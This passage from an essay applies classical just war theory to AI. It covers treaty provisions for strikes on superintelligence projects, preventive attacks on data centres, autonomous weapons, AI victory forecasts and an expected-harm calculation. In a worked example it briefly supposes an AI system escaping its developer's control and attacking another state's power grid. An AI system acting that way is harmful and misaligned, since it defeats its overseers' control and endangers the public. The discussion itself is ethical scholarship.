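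Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any state that breaches these limits in pursuit of superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the treaty. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting state must have "credible evidence" that the other state is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to do so. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, and the notes to the article reserve military action for cases where all other diplomacy has failed. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews its actions.

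The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and cites no just war author, although it uses several of the tradition's concepts. Whether the target state has signed the treaty matters for just cause. A state that signs and then secretly trains a prohibited system has broken its word to the other parties, which Vitoria and Grotius could both regard as an injury. This reasoning doesn't apply to states that never signed, but the draft covers them by treating the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party, so that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Pre-emption normally means stopping an imminent attack, but a training run may be months away from producing anything dangerous, and the government behind it may not plan to attack anyone.

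The precedents that Scher and colleagues list support different principles. The American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 followed Iraq's failure to comply with the weapons inspections that the United Nations set up after the Gulf War, so it is fairly close to Vitoria's rule on disarming an enemy who has done wrong. The Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 are closer to Gentili's expedient defence, because they aimed to stop a weapon that Iran did not yet have.

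Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, had made a similar proposal in *Time* magazine in 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike in a country outside the agreement, even at the risk of war. For him, building a large cluster of AI chips was sufficient grounds. The draft treaty gives some weight to intention, since it requires evidence that the activity is aimed at superintelligence. It also includes limits and a review that his short article lacked. Neither proposal explains what wrong a state has done if it never agreed to the ban.

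### A worked example

The following illustration does not come from any of these writers. State A learns that state B has begun a large training run on its own territory. A's analysts think the system may give B the power to dominate other countries, or may escape B's control and cause a catastrophe. B has attacked nobody and has signed no treaty on AI. A considers destroying the data centre.

For Vitoria, A would have just cause only if it knew that B had done a wrong serious enough for war, such as stealing the chips or already trying to attack A. Everything in the report by A's analysts could be right and A would still lack just cause. If the system escaped and began to attack A's power grid, A could defend itself at once. Vitoria also allows war to protect the innocent, but this would help A only if B was wronging the people it endangered, which is hard to show if B honestly believes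 that the run is safe.

Gentili would need to know much less, and would not require proof that B plans to attack. He would ask whether B is powerful and ambitious, whether A has a plausible reason for fear, and whether it is safer to act now than to wait. His argument about Spain applies well to the fear of dominance but less well to the fear of losing control, since he was writing about the ambitions of princes and not about accidents. His standard would also let B claim the right to attack first once it discovers that A is planning a strike, because B would then have a plausible fear of its own.

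Grotius would require A to know different things for each of its fears. To act against the danger of dominance, A must be morally certain both that the system will give B enough power to dominate it and that B intends to use that power against A. Technical estimates can support only the first point. If B's leaders had drawn up plans for conquest and begun the training run to carry them out, A might claim to be punishing a crime already under way.

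The danger of losing control involves no hostile intention, so A cannot meet that test. But Grotius held that the right of self-defence comes from self-preservation and not from the attacker's guilt, so a man may defend himself even against a sleepwalker or a madman (II.1 §3). On that principle, B's good faith would not rule out an attack on its data centre. A would still need to know that the danger was immediate and certain and could not be avoided in any other way. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, which is alarming but far from certain.

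A could argue that the run is itself a crime. Grotius wrote that someone who starts a fire or breaks down a sea wall is guilty of all the deaths that follow, and that the remote and possible consequences of an act add to its gravity (II.20 §30). If B has knowingly started something it cannot control, it may have committed a wrong grave enough for any sovereign to punish. But A would have to show that B's recklessness was manifest, which is difficult while competent people disagree about the risk.

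Grotius's demand for certainty assumes that a state which waits will usually still be able to defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues deny this about superintelligence, because a state that loses control of such a system may have no second chance. This is a serious reason to accept less than certainty when everyone's life is at stake, but it does not settle how much less. A standard low enough to permit A's strike would also permit strikes on A if it began a similar training run. A treaty signed by both states would make the case easier, because they would have agreed in advance which training runs count as a wrong.

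## Last resort, probability of success and proportionality

None of Aquinas's three conditions covers the alternatives to war or its consequences. A ruler could meet all three and still fight when talks would have settled the matter, when he was bound to lose, or when even victory would ruin his country. Other writers dealt with these dangers, often while discussing something else, and modern theorists have turned their remarks into separate conditions.

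Last resort is the oldest of these ideas. Cicero argued in *On Duties* (44 BC) that discussion is proper to human beings and force to animals, so people may settle a dispute by force only where discussion is impossible. Vitoria made the point with a line from a comedy by Terence, that a wise man tries everything by words before he turns to force (§21). He told princes not to look for causes of war, and to go to war "only under compulsion and reluctantly" (§60).

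Vitoria held that if two kings claim a province whose lord has died, neither can prove his title, and one proposes to divide it, the other must accept, even if he is strong enough to take everything. If he refuses, he has no just cause for war (§28).

Suárez made last resort part of the definition of just cause. *Brief Notes on the "Just War"'s Theory According to Francisco Suárez* (Mantovanni, 2017) words his definition as a grave injury that "cannot be avenged or repaired in any other way", so a state that can still get redress peacefully does not yet have a just cause. Before fighting, a prince therefore had to state his grievance to the other side, ask for redress, and accept it if it was adequate (*On War*, sect. 7). Cardinal Cajetan (1469–1534), an Italian Dominican who wrote a standard commentary on Aquinas, also held that a prince must accept satisfaction before a war, but thought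 he could refuse it once the fighting had started. Suárez held that necessity must justify continuing a war as well as beginning one. Faraco traces the requirement to Augustine, whom Suárez cites, but Augustine wrote only of necessity and set out no steps that a ruler must take first.

Grotius named conference, arbitration and drawing lots as three ways to avoid war. They appear in the headings to sections 7 to 9 of book II, chapter 23 of *De iure belli ac pacis*, in the Latin edition published under his Dutch name, de Groot (1939). The chapter is about doubtful causes. Grotius holds that a ruler who cannot tell which side is right must take the safer course and stay at peace, and the three methods are ways of doing so. They are therefore narrower than the modern condition of last resort, which applies even when the wrong is obvious. If two claims are equal, drawing lots is as fair as fighting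 a battle, and nobody is killed.

Modern writers usually take last resort to require an honest judgement about whether any remaining alternative has a good chance of working. Taken literally, the criterion would forbid every war, because a government can always propose further talks.

### Autonomous weapons and the threshold for war

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2008 that robotic soldiers would make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war. In a democracy, a government that wants to fight has to persuade the public that the losses will be bearable, and the public mainly counts the deaths of its own soldiers. Governments already respond by choosing safer ways of fighting and buying technology that reduces their casualties. The roboticist Noel Sharkey likewise considered body bags among the strongest deterrents to military action. Heather Roff raised related objections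 in 2015, and Pope Leo XIV similarly complains in *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI lowers the threshold for violence (paragraph 197).

The usual reply is that last resort is a duty of leaders, not a property of weapons. If a president starts a war without trying diplomacy, the war is unjust for the same reason whether the president sends robots or conscripts. On this view, Asaro's argument is a prediction that leaders with robot armies will break the rule more often.

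That is logically correct, but the prediction still matters. Since the sovereign judges his own case, the practical restraints on him are the people who can object and the losses he will suffer. Autonomous weapons reduce those losses and may give fewer people a reason to object. They could also distort his judgement, since a leader who expects a quick and painless war will find it easier to believe that diplomacy has failed.

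The objection is weaker when it is based on proportionality. In this version, each war fought with autonomous weapons may do less harm, so more wars will seem proportionate and total harm will rise. Testing this would require estimating the length and severity of a series of wars that have not happened, and how each would affect the next. Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just war theorist, saw the same difficulty in the Prussian general Moltke's claim that the kindest way to fight is to end a war quickly. Breaking the rules of war may shorten the fighting or may provoke the enemy to break them too, and Walzer concluded that no general rule covers such cases.

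A missile that hits only its target can still be part of a war that does far more harm than the wrong it was meant to redress. Some defenders of autonomous weapons are therefore mistaken to infer from a weapon's precision that wars fought with it will be proportionate.

### How sure of victory a ruler must be

Cajetan was the first to make expected success a condition of a just war. He held that a ruler who starts a war must be morally certain of winning, because otherwise he exposes his own people to losses greater than anything they stand to gain.

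The philosopher Gregory Reichberg notes in *Suárez on just war* (2011) that Suárez often read Aquinas through Cajetan's commentary. But Suárez rejected Cajetan's rule that a prince must be certain of victory before going to war (*On War*, sect. 4). He replied that such certainty is almost impossible for human beings, that a state sometimes does better to fight at once than to wait for it, and that the rule would prevent a weaker prince from ever making war on a stronger one. Suárez instead required the prince to make himself as certain as he can and to weigh the hope of victory against the risk of loss. If defeat is more likely than victory, the prince should almost always avoid an offensive war, but he should still fight a defensive one because he has no choice.

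Histories of the probability-of-success condition sometimes misattribute it. Political Theology Network's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War* follows Rob McLaughlin in calling it an innovation of Vitoria and Suárez. Vitoria's lecture on war contains no such condition, and Cajetan died five years before Vitoria gave it. The closest Vitoria comes is a rule that an army may not bombard a fortress full of innocent people if taking it would make little difference to the outcome of the war (§37).

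Modern lists usually drop Suárez's distinction between attack and defence, so the requirement of a reasonable probability of success seems to forbid small countries from resisting much stronger invaders. McInerney's *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion* uses the example of Belgium. On 2 August 1914 Germany demanded free passage for its army. The Belgian chief of staff told the Crown Council that the army could not stop the Germans alone, but the government refused the demand. Most people still think Belgium was right to fight, although by McInerney's account resistance delayed the invaders by two days and about 30,000 Belgians became casualties in the course of the war.

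McInerney tries to save the probability of success condition by broadening the definition of success. A hopeless defence can damage the aggressor's army enough to prevent its next invasion, and it can show other states that aggression brings heavy losses. Either result would protect somebody, so Belgium might have met the condition. This may be true of Belgium, but the broader definition makes the condition very easy to meet, since almost any resistance might discourage some future aggressor and nobody can check this beforehand. Suárez's exemption for defensive wars is simpler and also allows Belgium's resistance. The US Catholic bishops likewise accepted that defending key values may be right even against great odds.

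### AI forecasts of victory

Of all the just war conditions, probability of success seems best suited to assessment by a computer. Governments usually overestimate their own chances, and observers sometimes make the opposite mistake, as when Western experts expected Kyiv to fall within days in February 2022. An AI system could take in far more intelligence than any human staff and would feel no anger, fear or wounded pride.

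In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) sets out this case and then argues against it. Some of his objections are technical: language models invent facts, biased data produce biased forecasts, and errors inside an opaque system are hard to find. These problems may lessen as the technology improves. Renic also argues that statistics on army size, equipment and finance leave out morale, will and luck, which often decide wars.

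Renic's more lasting objection is that military success has no common measure. For Ukraine, success might mean recovering Crimea, recovering everything it has lost since 2022, or merely surviving as an independent state. The right standard varies between wars and can change during one, so patterns in past wars may be a poor guide. Choosing among these aims also means deciding what a just peace is and how many lives it is worth. Renic considers these moral and political questions that no technique can settle.

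His historical examples show what happens when a government measures the wrong thing. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and neglected the country's history and politics. In Libya in 2011, a forecasting system would have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory over Gaddafi's forces, but the country collapsed afterwards.

A government could partly answer this objection by choosing its aims first and then requesting a separate forecast for each, including the state of the country five years after victory. Suárez told princes to become as certain as they could, so he would presumably have wanted any forecast that was better than the generals' own. But the Libyan case suggests that governments don't always ask what will follow victory, and a confident numerical forecast may make them less likely to.

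Renic also worries about limited strikes, where the main question is whether they will escalate into open war. He thinks AI could help leaders predict an enemy's response, but that fast systems also strengthen the human tendency to prefer action to inaction. As a partial parallel, he cites a report that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender. He proposes deliberately leaving some slack in the process so that people have time to weigh legal, moral and political objections. Vitoria's demand that a king hear the opponents of a war requires the same kind of delay.

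### Wars that cost more than the wrong

Vitoria gave the clearest early statement of proportionality in an aside, while discussing whether people who fought an unjust war in good faith must pay for the damage (§33). He wrote that a war can be just in itself but unlawful because of its circumstances. A prince must give up his right to a city if recovering it would lead to great slaughter, new wars and the ruin of many other cities. For example, even if the King of France had a good claim to Milan, he could not enforce it by a war that brought intolerable suffering on both France and Milan, because the war had to be for the good of one or the other.

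Vitoria also argued, in a passage quoted in *Francis de Vitoria*, that each nation is part of the whole world, so a war that benefits one province is unjust if it injures the world or Christendom.

In *De iure belli ac pacis* (II.24), Grotius advised rulers with a just cause to give up, in many cases, their right to fight, especially when it was a right to punish. He wrote that the first duty of Christians, if not of all human beings, is to forgive wrongs readily, and he quoted Seneca's remark that nothing is more glorious than a prince who leaves an injury to himself unpunished.

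The same chapter contains a rule for comparing good and bad results that differ in size and in how strongly an act tends to produce them (§5). A ruler may choose an act that tends more to the evil than to the good if the ratio of the good to the evil is larger than the ratio of the act's tendency to the evil to its tendency to the good. If "tendency" means probability, this is the modern method of multiplying the size of each result by its probability and comparing the products.

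### An expected-harm calculation

The following hypothetical example does not come from any of these writers. A government believes that an AI project abroad carries a 1 per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. A war would remove the risk but would kill 10 million people. The war passes a simple comparison of expected deaths, because 1 per cent of 8 billion is 80 million. It also passes Grotius's rule, because the harm avoided is 800 times larger than the harm done, while the harm done is only 100 times more likely.

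The test rules out very few wars. If the risk of everyone dying is 1 per cent, it would allow any war that killed fewer than 80 million people, which is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. If the risk is 10 per cent, the limit would be 800 million. Proportionality was supposed to make rulers give up a war over Milan, but almost any war seems proportionate when the possible loss is everyone alive.

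The result also depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can check. The break-even risk is 1 in 800, or 0.125 per cent. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths fall to 8 million and the war fails the test. Forecasters have no record of past extinctions to help them distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one, so a government that wants the war can easily find an analyst who supports the higher figure.

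The calculation also assumes that the war will remove the risk. If it has only a one in eight chance of doing so, the expected benefit drops to 10 million lives, which equals the number of lives lost in the war. The war might also increase the danger, for example if other states hid their projects and rushed to finish them.

Last resort also affects the proportionality calculation, because the war should be compared with the best peaceful alternative rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a treaty would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent without killing anyone. The war could then remove only the last 0.1 per cent, saving 8 million expected lives but killing 10 million people, so it would now be disproportionate.

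The calculation leaves out whether anyone has done wrong. The result is the same whether the 10 million victims live in the country that runs the project or in a neutral country that makes its chips. Vitoria would have required a wrong before starting the calculation. He also considered whether soldiers may kill enemy children who will probably grow up to fight. He thought someone might be able to defend the practice, but he rejected it, writing that "it is intolerable that any one should be killed for a future fault" (§38). That passage is about deliberate killing, and Vitoria allowed unintended deaths in a just war if there was no other way to fight it (§37). But it shows that he did not think a large enough future danger could justify everything. Just cause and last resort therefore have to provide most of the restraint on a war against a risky AI project.

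### The Pope's rejection of just war theory

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, Leo XIV called just war theory "outdated" (paragraph 192), though he kept a right of self-defence in the strict sense. His two main reasons were that governments have abused the theory to justify their wars and that modern weapons are too destructive. Note 182 warns against preventive attacks.

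Both reasons have precedents in the tradition. Vitoria also distrusted princes' belief in their own cause. The objection to destructive weapons is a judgement of proportionality, much like his argument about Milan, though the harm at stake is far greater.

Reichberg and the theologian Tobias Winright replied that the encyclical itself uses just war criteria. They are right about the encyclical's logic, because anyone who permits self-defence and condemns preventive attack is judging which causes for war are just. The US bishops had also used just war theory in 1983 to restrain nuclear strategy, so the theory's record includes more than abuse by governments.

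Still, Leo's first reason is about how people use the theory, so a logical point does not fully answer it. A government that wants a war can interpret each of the six conditions in its favour, while a rule that permits only strict self-defence leaves less room for interpretation. But a narrow rule may forbid some wars that the older writers thought right, such as those Grotius defended as punishment for crimes against other peoples. The disagreement was still unresolved when the cardinals met in June 2026.

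The dispute over the name makes little difference to the case for bombing a foreign data centre. If its owners have attacked nobody, the strike is preventive, and both Leo's warning and Grotius's objection to Gentili apply directly.
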